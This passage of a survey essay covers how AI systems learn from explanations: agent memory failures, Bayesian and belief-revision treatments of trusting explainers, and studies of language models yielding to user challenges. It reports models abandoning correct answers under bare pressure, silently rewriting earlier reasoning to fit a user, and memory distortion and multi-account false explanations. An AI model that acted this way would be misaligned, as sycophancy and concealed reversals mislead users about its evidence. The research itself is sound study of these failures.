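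One harmful change came from a fact a user had taught TeachMe, that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. The fact helped with a hidden question about how birds find places, but TeachMe also retrieved it for a question about which animal uses gills to breathe. There, the irrelevant fact shifted the scores just enough to change the answer from salmon to penguins.

The researchers examined 50 failures from the main test. In 54% of them, the right fact was in memory but TeachMe did not retrieve it. In 24% the fact had never been stored, in 12% the proof was poor, and in 10% TeachMe chose a worse proof over a good one. A large part of the trouble was that the search relied on matching words, and a question about picking up coins shares few words with "A penny is made of copper." In a separate check, a search that returned five sentences included the needed fact only 51% of the time.

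TeachMe's memory held at most about 2,000 facts. A larger memory would contain more sentences that contradict one another, and TeachMe had no way to resolve these contradictions.

### What newer memory systems changed

Many language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, now have a memory that lasts between conversations. A model often selects what to store, rewrites it, and updates it as more information arrives, whereas in TeachMe a person entered or approved each stored fact. Automating these steps saves the user effort, but the stored version may differ from anything the user said.

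Memory systems now sometimes make more errors in using a memory than in retrieving it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested several systems and found that, in 61% to 62% of the errors in three of them, the system retrieved the relevant memory but the model used it badly. But results varied a lot between systems. In a task where a memory conflicted with other evidence, retrieval failures accounted for more than 95% of the errors in two systems.

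*Mem2ActBench* (2026) tested whether agents could use remembered details to fill in the settings of a software tool. Better systems made a larger share of their errors after retrieval, but failure to retrieve was still the most common error. This may be partly because the instructions only implied which details the agent needed, so it had little to search for.

Such percentages are hard to compare because researchers count differently. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts an error as a retrieval failure even when the memory never held enough detail. By that definition, TeachMe's share would be 78%. The percentages also depend on each other. If retrieval improves and nothing else changes, errors after retrieval become a larger share of the total, even though models haven't become worse at using memories.

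*MemTrace* (2026) describes how retrieval still goes wrong. General memories about a person or topic can outrank the specific one that answers the question. Systems can also retrieve old facts instead of updates. For example, one system retrieved a count of 27 bird species although its memory also held the newer total of 32.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these cases, another language model judged that the agent failed because it followed a remembered item. These comprise 20% in which the item was false and 32% in which the agent misused a valid item, applied it where it did not belong, or followed it when a better one was available.

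False items in memory tend to last. *MemDoctor* (2026) deliberately distorted some of what a system stored during a conversation, and 80% of the distortions were still in memory at the end. The distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 points. Of the wrong answers, 97% cited the distorted record, so users who asked for the system's evidence would have seen a stored record that appeared to support the answer. Once the system learned that an answer was wrong, it found the source of the error 67% of the time and recovered the right answer 62% of the time, with up to five attempts.

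A person who has just explained something could check whether the system took it in by asking about it in different words. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) automates checks of this kind. If a question is only reworded, the same memory should still support the answer. If the new question is about something the memory doesn't contain, the system shouldn't fall back on an unrelated memory. The method can also change the memory and keep the question fixed, to see whether the answer changes to match.

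### What is lost in translation

Much of an explanation's meaning lies in when it applies, and this is easily lost. *MemFail* (2026) gives the example of Amara, who writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. A memory system stored that she writes one "only during certain visits to places". When a user asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system retrieved this vague version and answered "maybe". The memory held enough detail elsewhere to recover the real condition, but that detail was no longer attached to the fact about the postcards.

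Other forms also lose conditions. A mask over the background applies to every leaf in the training set, which is what the physiologist wanted. But if the houseplant's owner marks drooping leaves as irrelevant, she probably means only for plants in wet soil, and a mask can't express that condition. A rule can include it if she states it. If she doesn't, keeping the narrowest reading, as BabbleLabble does, is reasonable but may be wrong.

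People also leave out exceptions that they would supply if asked. TeachMe stored the statement that a penny is made of copper without exceptions, but British pennies made since 1992 are copper-plated steel, and a magnet picks them up. Someone who notices the problem can add the exception later as a second sentence, but this only helps if the system retrieves both sentences together. In the bird models, majority voting had removed the exceptions before training began, so a user had no way to tell the model that some crows differ.

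Systems often don't record how confident the person was in an explanation. When the expert gave TEIRESIAS a new rule, the system stored it with a strength of 0.8, but TeachMe stores a fact the same way whether the user is certain or guessing. BabbleLabble weighs its rules by how well they agree with one another, so a hesitant remark can count for more than a confident one. The contributions that Michiels and colleagues collect measure how much a feature matters rather than how confident the person is, since someone can be quite sure that drooping leaves deserve one point out of five.

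A system also needs to record why the person believes what she said. Suppose the owner called the soil soaking wet because a moisture meter showed it, and she later finds that the meter is broken. To find and reconsider every conclusion that depended on the meter, the system must have stored the reading as her reason, not just "the soil is wet".

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* proposes such a remedy for agents that learn from their own experience. It describes an agent that failed a task because it followed a remembered rule, even though the record of the attempt that produced the rule contradicted it. Its system, WikiTrace, links each memory to the record it came from, so the agent can check whether the evidence supports the memory and fits the current task. For a person's explanation, this record would be her own words, the question she was answering and any evidence she gave.

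## How far an explanation should change a belief

After storing an explanation, a system still has to determine how much to believe it. The houseplant's owner may have misjudged the soil, and the system may have had good evidence for recommending water. A listener who can put numbers on these possibilities can weigh them with Bayes' rule. Logicians have studied the same problem without numbers, by working out which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts existing ones.

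### Learning how a device works

*Show and tell* (Nam, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) compared how much people learn from explanations and from observations. Participants had to work out the hidden connections in devices with three lights, A, B and C. Any two lights could be connected in one direction, in the other, or not at all. This allows 25 possible devices, excluding the two arrangements that form a loop.

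A light with no incoming connection came on by itself half the time, and a light with an incoming connection did so 10% of the time. When a light was on, each connection leading out of it had a 90% chance of switching on the light it led to.

On each trial a robot could make one comment. It always told the truth, but it did not try to pick the most useful thing to say. Its comments had four forms:

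- B came on because A came on.
- B came on, but not because A came on.
- B would have come on if A had.
- B would not have come on, even if A had.

The researchers also programmed an ideal learner, which starts by giving each device a probability of 1/25. After trial t it updates the probability of each device d:

P_t(d) ∝ P_{t−1}(d) × Σ_e P(x | e) × P(e | d)

Here x is the robot's comment, and e is a complete account of the trial, including which lights came on and which connections worked. The learner can't see the connections, so it adds up the probabilities of every account that fits the lights and the comment. It then scales the results so that the 25 probabilities add to 1. The comment "B came on because A came on" rules out every device in which A cannot switch on B, either directly or through C.

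The 156 participants each studied six devices for ten trials per device. The table shows how many connections they had correct after the last trial. Random guessing would get a third correct.

| What participants received | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lights only (50 people) | 43.6% | 26.7–55.0% |
| Comments only (53 people) | 70.6% | 50.8–86.1% |
| Both (53 people) | 66.7% | 47.0–86.5% |

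Participants' estimated accuracy at the start was 45.7%, so on average they learned nothing from ten observations. The intervals are wide, but in a direct comparison over all trials, people who received comments did significantly better than people who saw only the lights. Adding the lights to the comments made no significant difference for participants, although the ideal learner was most accurate with both.

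People who had both the lights and the robot's comments seem to have largely ignored the lights. For 48 of the 53, a version of the ideal learner that used only the comments matched their answers better than a version that used everything. Nam and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the robot because they knew it never said anything false. Ignoring the lights would have hurt their answers more if the robot had made mistakes.

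The comments helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. People who saw only lights switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of their responses, compared with 6.6% for people who had only comments. The two groups corrected wrong answers about equally often.

Participants also drew some conclusions that the ideal learner did not. After hearing that B came on but not because of C, they were more likely to think that A drives B (31.4%) than that B drives A (22.0%), while the ideal learner judged B driving A more likely. Perhaps participants assumed that A must have turned B on if C had not, although B could have come on by itself.

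Part of the advantage of explanations may come from timing. "B because A" implies that A came first, but participants saw only which lights ended up on. If they had watched the lights come on in order, they might have learned more from observation.

### The calculation with two lights

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the device has only two lights, A and B, and three equally likely possibilities: A drives B, B drives A, or there is no link. The activation rates stay the same.

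If A drives B, A comes on half the time. When A is on, B stays dark only if the connection fails and B does not come on by itself, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Both lights come on with probability 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455. The figure is the same if B drives A, and it is 0.25 if there is no link. Dividing each figure by their total, 1.16, gives the probabilities after a listener has seen both lights on: 0.39 for "A drives B", 0.39 for "B drives A" and 0.22 for "no link".

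More observations would do little to show whether light A drives light B or B drives A. The lights come on together equally often in either case, and A comes on alone in 4.5% of trials if A drives B and in 5% if B drives A.

Now Nina, who knows the device, says, "B came on because A did." If she were as truthful as the robot, the listener could be certain that A drives B. Suppose instead that she would say this with probability 0.9 if A drives B and 0.05 otherwise. Then

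P(A drives B | her explanation) = (0.39 × 0.9) / (0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.05) = 0.92

One sentence has made one of two equally likely hypotheses more likely than the other, which hundreds of observations might not have done. Bayes' rule multiplies the listener's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. In the table, only the explainer changes.

| Explainer | Chance of saying it if A drives B | Chance of saying it otherwise | Ratio | Listener's new probability |
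|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.92 |
| Careless | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Says it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Usually wrong | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

To judge a source's reliability, a listener needs to know what the source says both when a claim is true and when it is false. If A is to blame in 90% of devices, someone who always blames A will be right 90% of the time, but her explanations will carry no information about any particular device.

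The listener's initial belief matters too. A listener who had examined the wiring and thought there was only a 1% chance that A drives B should move to about 15% after hearing the careful explainer. Two people who hear the same explanation and trust the explainer equally can therefore still reasonably disagree if they started with different beliefs.

### What a reason adds to an assertion

Suppose Nina adds that she knows A drives B because the maker's wiring diagram has an arrow from A to B. The listener can now check the diagram. If it is for a different model and Nina had no other evidence, she would have said the same thing whatever the wiring was, so her statement has a ratio of 1 and the listener should go back to 0.39. If she had given no reason, the listener would have had nothing to check and would have stayed at 0.92.

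Reasons can also expose an error that several people share. Suppose Omar, who is as careful as Nina, agrees with her. If they reached their conclusions independently, the listener can multiply the odds by 18 twice, which gives a probability of 0.995. If they both read the same diagram, Omar's agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.92. A listener who thinks there is an even chance that they share a source should arrive at about 0.95. Asking each of them for a reason would settle whether they do, and if both cite the diagram, the listener can test both claims by checking it.

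When a reason fails, its conclusion can still be true, and the listener may have other grounds for believing it. But a weak argument can also leave the conclusion less probable than it was before. Suppose a sales representative has every incentive to prove that A drives B, and would have an 80% chance of having a test result to cite if it did. If she cites only the colour of the casing, the missing test result is evidence against her claim. A likelihood ratio of 0.2 lowers the claim's probability from 0.39 to 0.11. The same argument from someone without access to test results would not count against the claim in this way.

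### Which belief to give up

These calculations need a probability for every possibility, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. There are 25 possible devices without loops with three lights, 543 with four and 29,281 with five. Belief revision theory avoids probabilities by representing someone's beliefs as a set of sentences.

The main version is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. (Gärdenfors also proposed the account of explanation as the removal of surprise.) As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out, a set of beliefs K can change in three ways. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. Revision, K * p, adds p and keeps the result consistent. The usual definition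 builds revision from the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The listener first stops believing that p is false and then adds p. Six basic principles govern the result:

- Closure: she believes everything that follows from her beliefs.
- Success: she believes p.
- Inclusion: she adds nothing beyond what her old beliefs and p together imply.
- Vacuity: if p does not contradict her old beliefs, she gives up none of them.
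- Consistency: her new beliefs do not contradict each other, unless p contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: it makes no difference which of two logically equivalent sentences she hears.

No real person or program meets the closure principle. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it by treating the belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which is more than she actually believes.

The principles often don't determine which old belief to give up. Suppose a system believes that all plants with drooping leaves need water and that this plant's leaves are drooping. It then learns that this plant does not need water. It could give up the general rule or the observation about the leaves. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry and decisions, which he called their entrenchment, and giving up the least entrenched first. On this view, a system should usually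 keep laws of nature over single facts because laws explain more. But the rule about drooping leaves is only a rule of thumb, so it seems wiser to doubt it than to doubt an owner who can see the leaves.

When an observation conflicts with a general rule and a fact about a particular case, people usually doubt the rule. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) asked 62 participants to explain such conflicts. In one problem, people who are worried find it difficult to concentrate, and Alice was worried, but she did not find it difficult to concentrate. In 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify, participants changed or rejected a rule, for example by suggesting that people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite their worries. Few suggested that Alice was not worried.

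In a second study, another 60 people received explanations of this kind, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and decided what to keep, alter or discard. In 86% of cases they changed a rule or more than two statements. A third study, also with 60 people, replaced each general rule with separate statements about particular cases. Participants altered or discarded an average of 2.14 statements in the simplest problems and 2.87 in a harder set, although one change would have been enough in each. In the hardest set they made an average of 3.81 changes, although two would have been enough.

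Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions non-minimal and conclude that AI systems should not expect people to change their beliefs as little as possible. The first two studies give only weak support for this. The researchers counted any change to a rule as non-minimal, even an added exception, and they acknowledge that a standard logical method treats giving up the rule or the fact as equally acceptable. The third study is stronger evidence, because participants clearly changed more than consistency required. Those changes may still have been sensible, since learning that coping strategies protect Alice gives someone a reason to doubt the same claim about other worried people, which a contradiction without an explanation would not.

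### The same beliefs for different reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show that a list of someone's beliefs is not enough to work out how that person should revise them. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy only because he believes that she will do so if and only if the party supports it. When both men learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

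Logicians represent the difference with a belief base, a set that contains only the beliefs a person holds in their own right. The person's other beliefs follow from the base and disappear when they lose that support. The houseplant system would be like Bob if it kept the moisture reading as the basis for its belief that the soil is wet.

In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, the reader learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. This gives the reader no reason to believe that Cleopatra had a son, or that she had a daughter. Yet the original AGM model includes a principle called Recovery, under which regaining a belief restores every belief lost by giving it up, so the reader would again believe in both the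 son and the daughter. Contraction on a belief base avoids this result.

Pollock and Gillies take the criticism further in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*. They argue that a theory of belief revision cannot succeed unless it considers the arguments that support a person's beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves and the logical relations between them. New information can defeat those arguments.

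### Accepting a claim along with its reasons

The most disputed AGM principle for revision is Success, which requires a listener to believe whatever she hears. Shvo and colleagues define explanation without specifying how the listener revises her beliefs, and they allow AGM revision as one option. A listener who revised this way would accept any consistent story that implied the fact in question, however far-fetched. Several alternatives to AGM revision let her reject such a story.

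| Method | What happens to a claim that conflicts with existing beliefs |
|---|---|
| AGM revision | The listener accepts it |
| Screened revision | She accepts it unless it contradicts one of her core beliefs |
| Credibility-limited revision | She accepts it only if it belongs to a set of credible claims |
| Semi-revision | She accepts it only if it is worth more to her than the beliefs it contradicts |
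| Selective revision | She may accept part of it |

In *Explanations, belief revision and defeasible reasoning* (2002), Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari proposed that the listener should judge a claim together with the explanation offered for it. Their method works as follows:

1. The explainer supplies reasons that together imply the claim.
2. The listener adds the reasons to her belief base, even if this makes it inconsistent for the moment.
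3. She finds every minimal conflict, a set of sentences that cannot all be true but would be consistent if she removed any one of them.
4. She removes at least one sentence from each conflict. It may be an old belief or one of the new reasons.

If she removes a reason that the claim depended on, the claim goes too, unless something else she believes implies it.

In *Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents*, Falappa, García and Simari apply the method to a program that believes mercury and iron are metals, all metals are solid and nothing solid is liquid. Someone tells it that mercury is liquid and explains that mercury is a metal, the pressure is normal, and mercury is liquid at normal pressure. The explanation creates two minimal conflicts. Both include the rule "all metals are solid", so the program can resolve them by giving up only that rule.

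Deleting the rule would leave the program with no basis for concluding that iron is solid, so they keep it as a weaker rule that holds unless something counts against it. The program can then still conclude that iron is solid, but not that mercury is, because that would contradict what it now firmly believes. The owner's remark that leaves also droop when roots rot should likewise weaken the rule that drooping leaves mean thirst rather than delete it, since drooping is still a useful sign of thirst.

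The program could also have resolved the conflicts by rejecting the claim about the pressure. The method gives no reason to prefer either choice, so someone has to supply an order of preference. The method also checks only explanations that conflict with something the listener believes, so a made-up explanation that causes no conflict passes unchecked.

Falappa and colleagues also restrict their method to situations that stay the same while the listener learns more about them. If the houseplant's owner reports next week that the soil is dry, this week's report may still have been true. A system that treated the two reports as conflicting could wrongly rate the owner as unreliable.

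Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, object that the 2002 method lets a listener reject a claim even after hearing an explanation for it. In their example, Alice believes that worried people have insomnia, and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie doesn't have insomnia, because he has a coping strategy that prevents it. Under the 2002 method, Alice could reject this explanation and go on believing that Charlie has insomnia. Under their method, she must accept Bob's claim, though she can choose which of her old beliefs to drop. She may even stop believing that Diana has insomnia.

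The measure of how much Alice changes her mind is the number of conclusions she gains or loses, divided by the number she holds before or after the change. If she changes only her view of Charlie, the result is 3/6, or 0.5. If she also gives up her conclusion about Diana, it is 4/6.

Vasileiou and Yeoh intend their method as a model of how people respond, and it may help an AI system predict what a trusting user will believe. It would be a poor rule for the system itself to follow, because anyone who could invent a consistent explanation could make the system believe anything.

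### Probabilities and sets of beliefs

Bayes' rule takes account of small differences in reliability, so a careful explainer moves a listener's probability for a claim to 0.92, and a careless explainer moves it to 0.66. In AGM belief revision, the listener comes to believe the claim in both cases. But as the example of Alice's tan showed, Bayes' rule can't correct a listener who has given the truth a probability of zero, whereas belief revision is designed to handle such contradictions.

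Defining belief as giving a claim a high enough probability, such as 0.95, conflicts with the closure principle. Under that principle, someone who holds 20 independent beliefs at 0.95 each must also believe that all 20 are true, but the probability of that is only 0.36. An AI system that stored those 20 beliefs as certain facts would be overconfident in any conclusion that depended on all of them.

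The approaches can still support each other. The method of Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari needs an order of preference for deciding which sentence to cut, and estimates of reliability can provide one. In the mercury case, a program that gave its rule about metals a 10% chance of being wrong and a chemist's statement about the pressure a 1% chance would have reason to cut the rule. Records of who said what and why can help a Bayesian listener avoid counting the same evidence twice.

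### When explainers disagree

Suppose that, after both lights come on, Nina says, "B came on because A did," while Omar says, "A came on because B did." A third possibility is that there is no link. Each expert gives the right explanation with probability 0.9 and each of the two wrong ones with probability 0.05. If their errors are independent, "A drives B" and "B drives A" end up with a probability of 0.49 each. The probability of "no link" falls from 0.22 to less than 0.02, because both experts would have to be wrong for it to be true. A system that discarded both explanations because they conflict would lose this information.

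If Omar is careless and would blame B with probability 0.3 even when B was not responsible, the probability of "A drives B" rises to 0.84. That is still lower than the 0.92 it would be without his explanation.

The disagreement is also evidence about how careful the experts are. If both were as careful as the listener assumed, the chance of this particular disagreement was less than 4%. If she initially thought there was a 10% chance that each expert picks an explanation at random, she should raise that to about 24% for each after hearing them disagree.

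Asking for reasons may reveal that the experts agree about more than they seem to. Nina may have read the diagram while Omar watched which light came on first, so the listener can ask whether the diagram is for the right model. The listener can also run a test for which the two explanations predict different results. If she switches A on by hand, B should light 91% of the time if A drives it and 50% of the time otherwise. The probability that A drives B then falls from 0.49 to 0.15 if B stays dark, or rises to 0.64 if B lights up.

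### When one explainer repeats herself

If Nina gives the same explanation three times, has learned nothing new and meant what she said the first time, the listener should stay 92% sure. A listener who treated each repetition as new evidence would multiply the odds by 18 three times and become more than 99.9% sure.

Repetition can add some evidence. If half of Nina's false statements are slips of the tongue that she would not make twice, hearing her repeat the statement would raise the probability to about 0.96. Hearing it a third time would add almost nothing. Hearing that she had rechecked the device in a different way would be much more informative, because the second check could have contradicted her.

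A system with a memory can also count one explanation more than once, even if nobody repeats it. It might store Nina's explanation, a summary of the conversation and a conclusion drawn from the summary, then later retrieve all three and treat them as separate support. To avoid this, it has to trace each one back to Nina.

### When the explainer wants to deceive

Suppose now the listener thinks there is a 20% chance that Nina would say A drives B whether or not it was true, like the roofer who blames every fire on thatch. The probability that A drives B should then rise only to 0.71, and it could not rise above 0.76 even if honest speakers never made mistakes. Hearing the explanation should also raise the listener's suspicion of Nina from 20% to 39%, because a deceiver was certain to give it.

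Reasons help here if those given for false claims are less likely to survive a check. Suppose that 95% of the reasons given for true claims survive, but only 20% of those given for false claims do. If Nina's reason survives, the listener can raise the probability from 0.71 back to 0.92. If it fails, the listener should lower the probability to 0.13. A deceiver who expects a check will therefore prefer reasons that nobody can check, such as a private conversation with the manufacturer. The listener should give such reasons little weight unless honest explainers would often have nothing better to offer.

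A record of accurate explanations offers only limited protection against deception. A deceiver can explain matters she doesn't care about accurately for months, then lie once about a matter she does care about. The listener would do better to ask how reliable the speaker has been when she had something to gain by lying.

An AI system that learns from many users can also be misled by one person who submits the same false explanation from many accounts. If the system treats each account as an independent witness with a likelihood ratio of 18, three accounts are enough to raise a claim from 1% to 98%. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of support, and the system needs evidence that the people behind them had separate grounds for what they said.

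## How language models respond when told why they are wrong

Language models accept correct challenges to their answers more often than incorrect ones, but they also abandon many right answers when a user gives a bad argument or confidently asserts that the answer is wrong. Training that reduces sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence) can increase stubbornness (keeping a wrong answer despite good evidence), and vice versa.

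### Explanations in the prompt

The simplest way to explain something to a language model is to put the explanation in its prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B. For each model, they collected questions it had got wrong without help. They put six of these questions and their right answers in a prompt, with or without an explanation of each answer, and then asked the model new questions. The explanations came from people, the tested model, GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, and all supported the right answer. The table shows average accuracy across the four models.

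| Task | Right answers only | Model's own explanations | GPT-4o-mini's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 79.1% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 77.3% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 72.4% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | 80.1% | not available |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 67.1% | 87.7% | 90.0% | not available |
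| Judging causes in short stories | 61.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | not available |
| School mathematics | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.8% | not available |

GPT-4o-mini's explanations helped a great deal with sarcasm and logic but made much less difference on other tasks. Human explanations lowered accuracy on commonsense questions by about two points and raised it by 0.2 points on the inference task.

The large gains may have little to do with the content of the explanations. The prompts that contained explanations also included an instruction for the model to explain its own answer, so much of the benefit could come from getting the model to reason. Telling a model to reason step by step, with no examples, raised accuracy from 51.6% to 80.6% on logic and from 56.6% to 75.2% on sarcasm.

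Dhaini and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by shuffling them, so that each example came with another example's explanation. Accuracy fell by 3.8 to 10.2 points on average, depending on who had written the explanations. Explanations from an unrelated task lowered it by 7.5 points.

These drops are relative to matching explanations, but the published figures also allow a rough comparison with having no explanations. On the logic task, GPT-4o-mini's explanations gave 92.6% when they matched and about 74.5% when shuffled, still above the 67.1% for right answers alone. On the inference task, human explanations gave 76.2% when they matched and about 65.6% when shuffled, below the 72.4% for right answers alone. Mismatched explanations can apparently help on one task, perhaps by encouraging the model to reason, and do harm on another. However, the prompts used different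 examples, so a gap of a few points means little.

Surprisingly, picking the models' most faithful explanations raised accuracy by only about one point on average. The researchers' two automated measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results for roughly half of the explanations.

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that the content of explanations had a clearer effect on models trained with them. The models sorted online posts about opioids into six categories, such as misuse and recovery. Each explanation was the passage that an annotator thought justified the label. The table shows the accuracy of T5-11B, an older language model.

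| Explanation supplied with the post | Posts labelled by experts | Posts labelled by trained amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separately trained model) | 71.4% | 80.9% |
| Annotator's passage | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Passage written by another model | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| Random sentence from the post | 69.6% | 68.3% |

Adding text did not help by itself, and adding a random sentence made performance considerably worse on the second set of posts. But the annotators chose each passage to support a label they had already picked, so the passage could hint at that label without naming it. A person correcting a model in conversation often knows the right answer too, but this kind of help isn't available when nobody knows the answer.

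### Disputing a right or a wrong answer

A user who challenges an answer may be mistaken, so Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, challenged both correct and incorrect answers from models. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice questions in subjects including medicine and logic. For each model, they picked questions that another model had answered differently and presented that other answer as a user's objection. When the tested model was wrong, the objection was always right.

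The table shows how often the models adopted the user's answer. The last column uses Bayes' rule and those figures to give the probability that a user is right when the model accepts her challenge, assuming that she and the model were equally likely to be right beforehand.

| Form of the challenge | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Chance the user is right if the model accepts |
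|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request to assess another answer, with no reasoning | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
| The same, with about half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 60% |
| The same, with all of the reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| Both answers side by side, with no user involved | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |

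Adding full reasoning to a challenge made models 35 points more likely to accept it when it was correct, but also 29 points more likely to accept it when it was incorrect. A blunt assertion swayed them more than a complete argument did. When a user says "The answer should be C" and a model agrees, its agreement is almost no evidence that the user is right.

The quality of the user's argument had some influence on whether the models accepted it. Another language model scored both sides' reasoning out of 25 in 319 cases. When the tested models accepted the user's argument, it scored on average 0.9 points higher than their own, and when they rejected it, it scored 2.6 points lower. Scores typically varied by about 7 points, so many weak arguments still succeeded.

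When given a full but wrong argument, GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5% of its right answers and Llama-3.3-70B gave up 80.3%. The models rarely apologised. They tended to rewrite or drop their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer, so someone who read only the revised reasoning could think the model had found an error on its own.

Kim and Khashabi recommend that a user who wants to correct a model start a new session and ask it to compare both answers. This method gave the largest difference between correct and incorrect changes (24.6 points, compared with 21.1 for the full argument in conversation). But the wrong arguments in this study came from other models' attempts to answer correctly, and arguments written to mislead might be more persuasive.

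### Pressure and evidence

The right and wrong challenges in Kim and Khashabi's study had the same form, but Ma, Zou and colleagues compared unsupported pressure with real evidence in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the researchers gave the model a note with relevant evidence, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article. They presented the same note either as a reference or as what the user thought.

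| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers when pressured without evidence more often than they corrected wrong answers when shown evidence. That pattern is hard to defend, even though the columns cover different questions, those a model first got right and those it first got wrong.

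Giving a user's opinion less weight than a reference may be sensible, because users are often less reliable. But the Llama models were inconsistent in their caution about users. They corrected fewer errors when the evidence came as a user's opinion, but usually gave in when a user had no evidence.

On questions about common misconceptions, reference notes corrected only 7% to 17% of the same models' wrong answers. This may be partly because some of the notes did not settle the question. The dataset supplied only a link to a web page for these questions, so the researchers had to make their own notes from the page.

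These models are small, and the eight in Kim and Khashabi's study are no longer current. Newer and larger systems may give in less often, so the results are better evidence of which features of a challenge matter than of how often today's best models give in.

### When the user only says "Are you sure?"

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models four-option questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This challenge expresses doubt but gives no reason and no alternative answer. Lee found that its effect depends heavily on how long a reply the model can write.

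When Qwen3-4B's replies were limited to 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), it gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A test that allows only short replies can therefore make a model look worse at handling challenges than it is.

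Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be its initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it gives up, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge raises accuracy when the initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so the challenge helped. On a set of easier science questions, OLMo-2 7B had a threshold of 74% and an initial accuracy of 77%, and its accuracy fell slightly. A model that is nearly always right has few errors to correct, so even a small tendency to abandon right answers when challenged can lower its accuracy.

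An apology is a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. On one test, OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its replies by conceding the point, but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found much less hopeful results for empty challenges. The study used short-answer factual questions and separated what the user did (ask again, agree or say the answer was wrong) from any answer the user supplied. Models changed their answers mainly when the message contained an answer, whether right or wrong. Saying "I think that's wrong" made right answers less stable but corrected almost none of the wrong ones.

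One test examined 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. The model corrected two of them after further requests to answer again, and none in a new conversation. When told the right answer, it corrected between 75% and 95% of them, depending on how the message was worded.

The two studies may disagree because they asked different kinds of questions. Lee's models chose from four options and had room to work out which one fitted. Tran's models mostly had to recall a name or another short fact, and doubting an answer doesn't help a model that doesn't know the right one. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

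Tran also added a sentence from a retrieved text to questions the model kept getting wrong. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while those that didn't corrected at most 16%. A reason alone may therefore not be enough to correct a model. "Leaves also droop when roots rot" does not contain the words "stop watering", so the model has to infer the new advice. But the result doesn't show that models cannot make such inferences. If a sentence about a song leaves out the singer's name, nobody can work out from it who sang the song, whereas the remark about roots is a good reason to change the advice.

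### Where sycophancy comes from

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. It first learns to predict text (pre-training), then to imitate example replies to requests (instruction tuning), and then to favour the replies that people or other models rate higher (preference training). Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, because people often prefer replies that agree with them.

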